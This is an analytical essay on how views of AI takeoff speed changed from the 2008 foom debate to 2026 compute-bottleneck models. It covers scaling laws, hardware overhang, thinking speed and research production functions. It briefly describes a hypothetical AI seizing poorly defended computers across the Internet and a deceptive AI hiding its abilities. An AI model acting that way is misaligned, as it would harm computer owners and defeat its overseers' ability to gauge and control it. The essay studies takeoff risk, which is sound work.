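# From Foom to Compute Bottlenecks: How Views on Fast AI Minds Changed, 2008–2026

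## The 2008 debate: self-improvement, thinking speed and the case for a sudden takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. It is called "fast" or "hard" if it takes days to months, and "slow" or "soft" if it takes years or decades. Its length affects how much warning people would have and whether one project could get so far ahead that nobody else could restrain it. The best-known early argument for a fast takeoff, from 2008, was about a single program rewriting itself on hardware much faster than neurons. By the mid-2020s, the debate had shifted to whether many AI systems doing AI research would run short of chips for their experiments.

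The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the research organisation Forethought applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky used it more narrowly, for an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms.

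Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They used "foom", a word that imitates the sound of an explosion, to mean a very rapid rise of one AI system from modest ability to far beyond human ability, driven mainly by self-improvement. Hanson did not deny that machine minds could change the world quickly, but he doubted that one of them would do it alone.

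### From y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y)

Yudkowsky began with the history of life. In an earlier post, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he distinguished the process that makes improvements from the thing it improves. Natural selection improved brains for hundreds of millions of years, but those brains hardly ever changed how natural selection worked. Human brains then improved science and technology, but these didn't change the brain's design. In both cases the improver stayed roughly constant while its products accumulated.

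At the start of December, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky used this history as evidence about returns. Under constant selection, brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times. He concluded that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. While human brains stayed constant, they had produced knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or a little faster.

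His next premise was that an AI able to understand and rewrite its own code would end the separation, because it would also improve its own ability to make improvements. He illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the holder spends the interest, the total received is $20 after two years and $30 after three. This total follows a straight line, y = m·t, and depends only on time. If the holder puts every payment into more bonds, income depends on how much has already accumulated. The equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the compound-interest curve, y = e^(m·t). In general, a process y = f(t) turns into dy/dt = f(y).

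A single improvement does not create such a loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a friend earning $100,000 a year who buys one $10,000 bond, spends the $500 coupon every year and believes he has discovered compound interest. His income has risen by half a percent and will stay there. Yudkowsky thought a self-optimizing compiler was similar, because it rewrites itself once, perhaps runs 50% faster, and then has nothing further to gain. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement and then stalled.

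An AI would contain a whole chain of these links, from its basic algorithms through its methods and knowledge to the work it does, and that work would include improving the algorithms. Yudkowsky expected such a chain to "either flatline or FOOM". The process dies out if each improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, and runs away if it leads to more than one. A soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of just the right strength all the way up, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. In the early years, human programmers would drive the system's progress, with no benefit from recursion. The real acceleration would come once the AI could do AI theory itself, at the level of someone able to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

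The mathematics alone does not support this conclusion. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky's next post, pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation contains no line between fast and slow. A bond paying 4% and a bond paying 400% follow the same equation. Growth can also do something other than flatline or explode. If dy/dt equals y raised to some power, growth reaches infinity in finite time when the power is above one, but when the power is between zero and one, growth continues without end and slows relative to what has accumulated. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think one could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations of this kind, and he kept to qualitative predictions. When readers pressed him, he answered that he was predicting only that the speed would miss the small part of the possible range that looks gradual to a human being. That prediction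 depends on how wide the range is, and the evidence for its width came from evolution, which had never acted on a mind that could redesign itself.

### Spare hardware and the speed of thought

Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement the "biggest, most interesting, hardest-to-analyze" break with the past. *Hard Takeoff* also relied on what people now call a hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists and that a new AI could use at once, so that its ability jumps when somebody finds the right software.

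The simpler kind of overhang was the quantity of available hardware. Yudkowsky pictured an AI on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if it uses the new machines so badly that ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, every later improvement applies to the enlarged system and so is more likely to produce others. Adding uranium to a pile can similarly turn it critical, although each atom behaves as before. Hominid brains took five million years to grow about fivefold, but Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

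Yudkowsky also described a "subtler" overhang in thinking speed, the number of sequential steps of thought a mind completes in a given time, compared with a human. Processors of the day ran at two billion cycles a second, 20 million times the rate at which neurons fire, which is about a hundred times a second at best. Neuroscientists had a "hundred-step rule", according to which anything the brain does in about a second must take fewer than a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel at each step. Yudkowsky suspected that this parallelism was mostly a workaround, used to look up stored answers because the brain is too slow to compute them afresh. If so, a mid-sized cluster with the right design could think much faster than a person while doing less computation in total. He argued that AI theory lagged so far behind hardware that, as soon as someone got the theory right,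 high-grade thought would jump from the speed of neurons to the speed of computers.

The argument depends on the suspicion about parallelism, because 20 million is a ratio of clock rates, not of thinking speeds. Yudkowsky put the brain at a hundred trillion computing elements. If every one of them did necessary work a hundred times a second, the total would be 10^16 operations a second, and one 2 GHz processor doing a single operation per cycle would run the same mind about five million times slower than the brain does. One commenter raised the general objection at the time that billions of slow elements working together don't need a high clock rate. Yudkowsky guessed instead that a mind about as formidable as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, perhaps even on one from 1996, but added that he had no real numbers behind the guess.

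In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky did work out what speed alone might do. He supposed that chip engineers were uploads, that is, human minds running as software on the chips they design. Computer speed grows as e^t with human engineers, where t is calendar time, but as e^y with uploaded ones, where y is the time they experience. Faster chips give them more experienced time per calendar year, so dy/dt = e^y. The first doubling of speed takes eighteen months, the next nine, and the next four and a half, so the infinite series would fit into three years if physics allowed it. Yudkowsky called the scenario not the "tiniest bit realistic" and, by his standards, not very interesting, since its minds were faster but no smarter.

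Yudkowsky noted in that exercise that if the engineers' sensors and manipulators were the limiting resource, the equation would have to describe those instead, and the loop would run only as fast as they improved. He also had to estimate how much chip design already depended on computing power. He guessed that engineers limited to ten-year-old computers would need nineteen months per doubling instead of eighteen. A commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Hanson reported that a chip expert, Jed Harris, also seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, another reader objected that a superintelligence would still have to test its hypotheses, which can require equipment like the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would need far less data than people assume.

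Yudkowsky held less firmly to any particular duration. When Hanson described him as predicting a takeoff within weeks, he replied that a week is not a short time for a machine, since a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in that time. He added that his argument would work equally well if the foom took two years.

### Why one large mind

Yudkowsky thought that a thousand small AIs would not do as well as one big one with the same total computing power. A human has about four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee, yet four chimps do not equal one human. Similarly, a thousand scientists who between them have read every paper in a field are no match for one who has read them all and can connect their contents directly by association and abstraction. The thousand must communicate through speech and writing, which carry very little compared with the information moving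 within a brain. He also argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and that more minds, faster minds, larger minds and better-designed minds each follow a different scaling law.

Human and chimpanzee brains differ in design as well as in size, and Yudkowsky granted that the improvements in "software" almost certainly mattered far more than the extra volume. The comparison is therefore good evidence that greater numbers cannot make up for a worse design, but it doesn't show how a thousand copies of an excellent mind would compare with one mind a thousand times as large. Neither Yudkowsky nor the admirers of group intelligence he criticized on this point had observed a hundred humans competing against one mind with a brain fifty times human size.

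*Permitted Possibilities and Locality* gave a second reason to expect a single winner. AI programs in 2008 could share databases, but hardly any could use what another had learned, because each research group built on a different architecture. Even two copies of the same program would in effect be thinking in different languages if each had formed its own concept of an apple. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI built differently, so it would keep the compounding gains to itself. Humans could share in those gains least of all, because nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain.

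### Hanson's replies

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself and emerge when it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade someone to invest in it, and gave Douglas Engelbart's work as the nearest real case. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a skilled team that pursued this plan, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart was held back by a lack of the thousands of small insights that useful tools also need, rather than by a few missing ideas. Such insights usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

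Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was like a bond with a low coupon. Better text editing made his engineers slightly more productive, but not enough to speed up the next round of improvement, and the engineers were not running on their own chips. The distinction is fair, but in making it Yudkowsky conceded that a loop of mutual improvement can exist and still produce little progress, so the strength of the loop has to be established. Hanson pressed this point, writing that dozens of factors speed one another up in ordinary economies, and the sum is nearly always plain exponential growth. A model with two factors and no diminishing returns will predict explosive growth whether or not it would happen in reality.

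Hanson also estimated that an AI would have to improve by some twenty orders of magnitude to go from less than one human's capacity to more than the whole world's. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant all of it to happen in a week. He expected some years of pushing the AI up to the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology, and the rest afterwards. He thought the visible flaws in human reasoning proved that minds could be much better than ours. Hanson agreed, but said this didn't make them easy to build, just as seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to build a car.

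The underlying disagreement was about what minds are made of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most basic design choices, from its content, meaning the many small things it knows. From his own experience of AI research, he thought the field had spent too much effort rearranging architectures and had given its systems too little content. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, the AI industry as a whole could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight.

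Hanson thought the most likely future ran through whole-brain emulations, or "ems", which are copies of scanned human brains running on computers. In *Emulations Go Foom* he described billion-dollar projects racing to make the first one. The winner would easily cut costs by several orders of magnitude, then struggle to cut them further. Its lead would hardly exceed a year, because its rivals would attract heavy investment and information would leak. Ems would be cheap to copy and could run at many speeds, and they would soon dominate an economy growing much faster than today's. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later look back at the exchange, Scott Alexander describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. That is right about how widely the gains would spread, but "gradual" understates the pace. Hanson thought past transitions pointed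 to world growth becoming a hundred or a thousand times faster some time in the next century, in a shift lasting several years.

In the comments, Shulman used Hanson's premise of cheap copies to argue against him. He said a project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies with identical aims, each at a thousand times human speed. He asked what such a group could not do if its members studied for a hundred years in eight hours of clock time and then split into a million copies. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay so united, noting that twins fight. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's models included minds as clever as people and cheaper to make, but left out the possibility of making those minds bigger, faster or better designed.

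### Outcomes that would count against the theory

Unlike most arguments of this sort, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* lists what should not happen if its argument is right. Yudkowsky mainly expected that programmers with only partial understanding would build a mind less intelligent than themselves but much faster at simple operations. The mind would reach the point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. It would then rise to the level of a very smart human, come to understand its own workings and foom. He also thought it possible that programmers with deep insight would design a mind from the start to modify itself safely.

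He ruled out three scenarios. In the first, a self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and stops there. In the second, an AI does little self-modification, and its programmers push it to human level, then to that of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, while it improves smoothly without gaining any insight into itself. The third was what he took to be Hanson's view, though he warned that he might have it wrong. In it, a varied population of specialised AIs, none more competent overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills and grow together along an exponential curve with a shorter doubling time.

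Yudkowsky's list included one more case, which large neural networks later made the most interesting. In it, programmers with partial insight build a mind that performs a number of tasks very well but cannot manage self-modification, let alone AI theory. The programmers improve it themselves, fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. It already uses huge amounts of hardware, or gains little from more, so a hundredfold increase would not cause a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought this case less likely but found nothing in his analysis to rule it out, and he said that if it happened, it would count against him to some degree.

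## What deep learning showed about compute, speed and copies

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had studied expert games, but AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules and was superhuman after three days.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected an AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge, which no single project could gather quickly. AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. Hanson had also expected AI firms to depend on components from a wide market, but one laboratory built this program around a single neural network. Within about two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better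 than any human, without the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky described in 2008. He admitted that the speed surprised him too.

Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero weak evidence on the question he had asked, which was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple tools that beat people at narrow jobs, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was another. But most software problems need complicated combinations of tools. He wrote that the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turned out to be.

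Hanson was right about breadth, since Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice. Training also took only three days because it used a great deal of hardware. The four Google AI chips Yudkowsky mentioned were what the program needed to play, not to train. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports 4.9 million training games at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, that is more than twelve years of continuous play, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once to finish in three days. Training compute, the hardware used to make a model, can differ enormously from inference compute, the hardware used to run it afterwards.

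### Scaling laws

The broad systems arrived as language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how the average error of these predictions, called the loss, depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. Each relationship followed a power law. For compute it was

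L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C is the training compute, spent on the best size of model, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million. The depth and width of the network made little difference within wide limits.

Deep learning progressed in a way that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had described in 2008. One simple architecture kept improving without the many specialised parts that Hanson thought necessary. But the improvement came from hardware and vast amounts of human writing, rather than from the insights Yudkowsky had expected.

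Research insight could still improve models without more compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Under the 2020 recipe, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), outperformed DeepMind's older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same training compute. Chinchilla also needs a quarter of the arithmetic per token, so the same chips can run about four times as many copies of it.

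Under such laws, if compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the loss falls by a smaller amount each year. The loss of OpenAI's recent models has instead fallen faster. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

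The steep stretch covers less than a year, and AI-driven research is only one possible cause. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and its president described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have scaled up several times in quick succession, because its stock of chips had kept growing. On that reading, the steep stretch reflects a backlog of human research and a modest hardware overhang.

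Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models like o3. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more inference compute.

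### What happened to the spare hardware

In the 2008 scenario, an AI running on a thousand processors suddenly gains thousands of times as many. Deep learning left much less room for this. The blogger 1a3orn's 2023 retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, dates the modern period from AlexNet (2012), an image classifier whose makers wrote it to run on graphics processors (GPUs), which let them train a far larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, growing about 65,000-fold. Developers trained the most capable models on the largest clusters they could assemble, so they could not give a new model five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

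A laboratory can run a finished model on the cluster that trained it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the same compute could generate about 4.2 trillion. If training took ninety days, the same chips at the same efficiency could produce 540,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, so the real number would be lower. Even so, a laboratory that finishes training its first human-level model will already have the hardware to run many copies of it.

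One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that laptops running language models that took a cluster to train partly support Yudkowsky's guess about a human-level mind on a desktop computer. Perhaps, the reader suggested, thinking takes little compute and only the search for the right algorithm takes a lot. Another participant answered that models small enough for a laptop were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning. Running such a model on a 2023 laptop falls well short of running a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop.

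### Clock speed and thinking speed

Yudkowsky's "subtler" overhang came from the ratio of 20 million between a processor's clock speed and a neuron's firing rate. Ege Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains why language models don't have that advantage. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but Nvidia's A100 chip needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to reach the next. Its fastest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has perhaps 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication must wait for the previous one to finish. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million clock ticks, so the model can produce 50 tokens a second in sequence.

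A commenter on the post converted this into about 20 words a second, roughly twenty times as fast as a person typing quickly, although a word of output is only a rough measure of a step of thought. Erdil concluded that models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He pointed out that a brain performs an estimated 10^15 operations a second, enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this figure measures the brain's total work, most of which happens in parallel, and not how many steps it can take one after another.

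Different hardware could be much faster. An engineer commenting on the post imagined a separate circuit for every connection in the network, which might run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, this design would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. Another participant replied that signals would need time to cross such a large machine, even at the speed of light. Developers can also gain speed by using fewer layers, though this somewhat reduces quality.

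More recent figures measure how much AI speeds up the people who use it. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around fourfold from Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and around twofold from METR's own research. Both organizations advise treating these figures with great caution. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. These gains are far below the twentyfold advantage in writing speed, partly because people still have to choose the tasks and check the results.

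### A million copies or ten thousand fast ones

Suppose a fixed set of chips can run 1,000,000 copies of a model at human speed. If copies could be traded evenly for speed, the same chips could run 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed. Either way, the chips would produce a million years of human-speed thought per calendar year.

Trading copies for speed works less well than that, because a chip must read the model's parameters from memory at every step and can then use them for many copies at once. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes and performs 2,000 trillion operations a second. Reading the parameters takes 33 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one copy's next token takes only a tenth of a millisecond. The chip can therefore serve about 330 copies in the time it needs for one. Cutting the number from 330 to one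 gains almost no speed and wastes nearly all of the chip's capacity. To go faster, the operator must split the model across more chips, which then spend more of their time exchanging results. Speeding the copies up a hundredfold would leave fewer than 10,000 of them, and ordinary GPUs might not reach that speed.

Fast copies can still be worth the loss when much of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a tenth of a project's steps must be done one after another, while the rest can be divided up freely. A million copies at human speed would finish it about ten times as fast as one human worker, because the sequential tenth would still take as long as before. Ten thousand copies at 100 times human speed would finish it nearly a thousand times as fast as that worker. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

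For work that can be split into independent parts, such as checking a million unrelated files, the slow copies are better because they use the chips more efficiently. Neither more copies nor faster thinking shortens a wait for something outside the model, such as a chemical reaction or an experiment on scarce chips. If such waits make up a tenth of the original schedule, the project can become at most ten times faster.

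### Scoring the 2008 predictions

1a3orn's retrospective examines the predictions on which Yudkowsky and Hanson differed and gives Hanson a slight lead.

| Question in 2008 | 1a3orn's verdict | Qualification or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Cyc still has customers |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men were very uncertain about dates |
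| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers mostly retrain from scratch |
| Will one project's improvements help others? | Hanson, who said yes | One reader thought 1a3orn had misread Yudkowsky's claim |
| Do algorithms matter far more than compute? | Hanson, who doubted it | Researchers first needed algorithms that could use the compute |
| Can the right architecture do without human knowledge? | No clear winner | Language models depend on human writing |

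The question about compute matters most for takeoff, because an AI that needs new hardware cannot become powerful overnight in a basement. Today's papers would certainly have saved researchers in 2008 years of searching, and one reader objected that they would have helped more than today's chips. But the scaling laws imply that today's methods would have produced much weaker models on 2008 hardware. By an OpenAI estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the compute in the largest training runs grew more than ten-thousandfold.

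The conclusion about sharing between projects is less certain. Ideas have spread much as Hanson expected, but learned knowledge has spread less easily. Developers routinely reuse published architectures and attach image systems to language models. Averaging the parameters of two networks can also combine their skills, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. For language models trained separately, readers disputed whether there was any practical method beyond training one on the other's output.

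Hanson's record also looks worse on a prediction that isn't in the table. He thought AIs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing.

Yudkowsky had listed which outcomes his view permitted and which it ruled out. By 2023 events looked most like a case he had said would count somewhat against him, in which a capable mind uses huge amounts of hardware and cannot redesign itself. The match has weakened since then, because models now contribute to AI research. He had ruled out a population of specialised AIs trading skills, and by 2023 none had appeared, since a few general models handled most tasks. The other two outcomes he ruled out concern what happens around and above human level, so they could not be tested in 2023.

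### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

By 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had become the main defender of a gradual takeoff, although he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his central prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output was then doubling about every 25 years. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a transformative system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable.

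Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it. Once AI has doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This is the same shrinking series as in Yudkowsky's 2008 exercise about uploaded chip engineers, so Christiano did expect runaway growth, but he expected it to begin in a large industry already using AI to speed up its research.

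Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage might be very short, perhaps a month or less. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies down if each neutron leads to 0.999 more but runs away if each leads to 1.001. He also doubted that people would see a warning in economic output, since regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road and a deceptive AI can hide its abilities.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both returned to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky noted that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, yet only the second led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technology, so easy gains could remain, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and would take such gains as soon as they appeared. This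 is a good reason to expect steady progress on whatever companies measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities nobody measures.

In 2013, Yudkowsky imagined minds running a million times faster than ours, which would experience in 21 hours as much time as passed between Socrates and Turing. He asked whether they would still need eighteen months to develop each new generation of chips. If chip development sped up in proportion to thought, each generation would take 47 seconds. Scott Alexander, who recounts the example, adds that at such speeds other inputs would limit progress.

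The two men struggled to find something to bet on. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to start small and rise smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a great leap within two years. His firm predictions applied only after an AI had passed the critical point, so the steady progress after this discussion could do little to refute them.

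### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a simulation to address this dispute in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model's central quantity is effective compute, the amount of hardware a developer can buy multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Its inputs include the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, the smaller amount needed to train one that can do a fifth of them, the growth of investment, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms.

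The feedback loop runs through the economy. More effective compute makes it possible to train AIs that can take over more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research. As they do this work, hardware and software improve faster and rising profits attract more investment, all of which adds to effective compute.

Astral Codex Ten (2023), Alexander's blog, reports Davidson's main result that AIs would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so it excludes physical jobs such as plumbing, which several readers raised as an objection. His central assumption was that full automation needs about ten thousand times as much effective compute as the 20% level. Reaching that level in three years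 requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year. Training compute that doubles every six months grows only fourfold a year, so the rest has to come from better software, higher spending and the AIs' own research.

Three years is slower than the weeks people associated with foom, but it would still leave governments little time to react. The estimate also depends on how much the tasks AI cannot yet do slow down everything else. One of the blog's readers objected that economists usually find labour and capital to be complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The reader added that nobody had evidence that AI could replace human researchers in R&D, although the result depended on it.

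## The compute-bottleneck argument and the attempts to measure it

The reader who doubted Davidson's 2023 model because labour and capital complement each other raised what became one of the strongest objections to a fast takeoff. AI progress depends on experiments, because researchers usually cannot tell by reasoning alone which training method will work. Experiments need chips, and adding more or faster AI researchers doesn't add chips. Once the researchers are using the existing chips as well as possible, more thinking doesn't help. Good ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress soon slows down.

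The argument applies to a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone keep accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave two reasons to study this case separately. It could happen within months because it would not require new chip factories, and regulators who track AI by counting chips would soon no longer know what the systems could do.

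Suppose a researcher spends five days thinking about what to try, then waits five days while the chips run the experiment. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes thinking in 72 minutes but still waits five days for the experiment. The cycle shrinks from 10 days to 5.05, which is nearly twice as fast, and even infinitely fast thought would only double the pace. This assumes that the AI runs the same experiment as the person. If it used its extra thinking to design a test that needed only one day of computing, the cycle would take 1.05 days, which is more than nine times as fast.

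### How far thought can replace computing

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI) and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, the scarcer input limits the pace of research. When σ is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

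If K and L both equal 1 today, R is also 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and R approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5, this ceiling is 2 when ρ = −1 and 2^5, or 32, when ρ = −0.2. The research cycle above is the case ρ = −1, where the formula adds the time spent thinking to the time spent computing.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
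|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other fields run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies that progress could reach at most roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing (σ about 0.7, ρ about −0.4) to conclude that a software explosion would die out before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Davidson could not tell exactly how they got that figure, but his reconstruction gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace.

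The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not the total amount. At 32 times today's pace, a laboratory would make more than two and a half years of software progress in a month. Such a burst would fade as ideas became harder to find, but it could be dangerous even if it never became a runaway process. Small changes in ρ make the difference between a modest speed-up and a very large one, and nobody had measured ρ for AI research when this argument began.

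### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

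Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Davidson explains this with the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have in abundance. Human firms take years to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not establish a better one. Nobody has observed a laboratory with a thousand times as much labour per chip, so assuming that ρ is zero is just as much an extrapolation. Such a laboratory would also have to test new ways of working, and some of those tests would need chips.

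Davidson next objects that chips matter to research only because they run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. On this view, better algorithms improve the largest runs too, so the number of these experiments stays fixed. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

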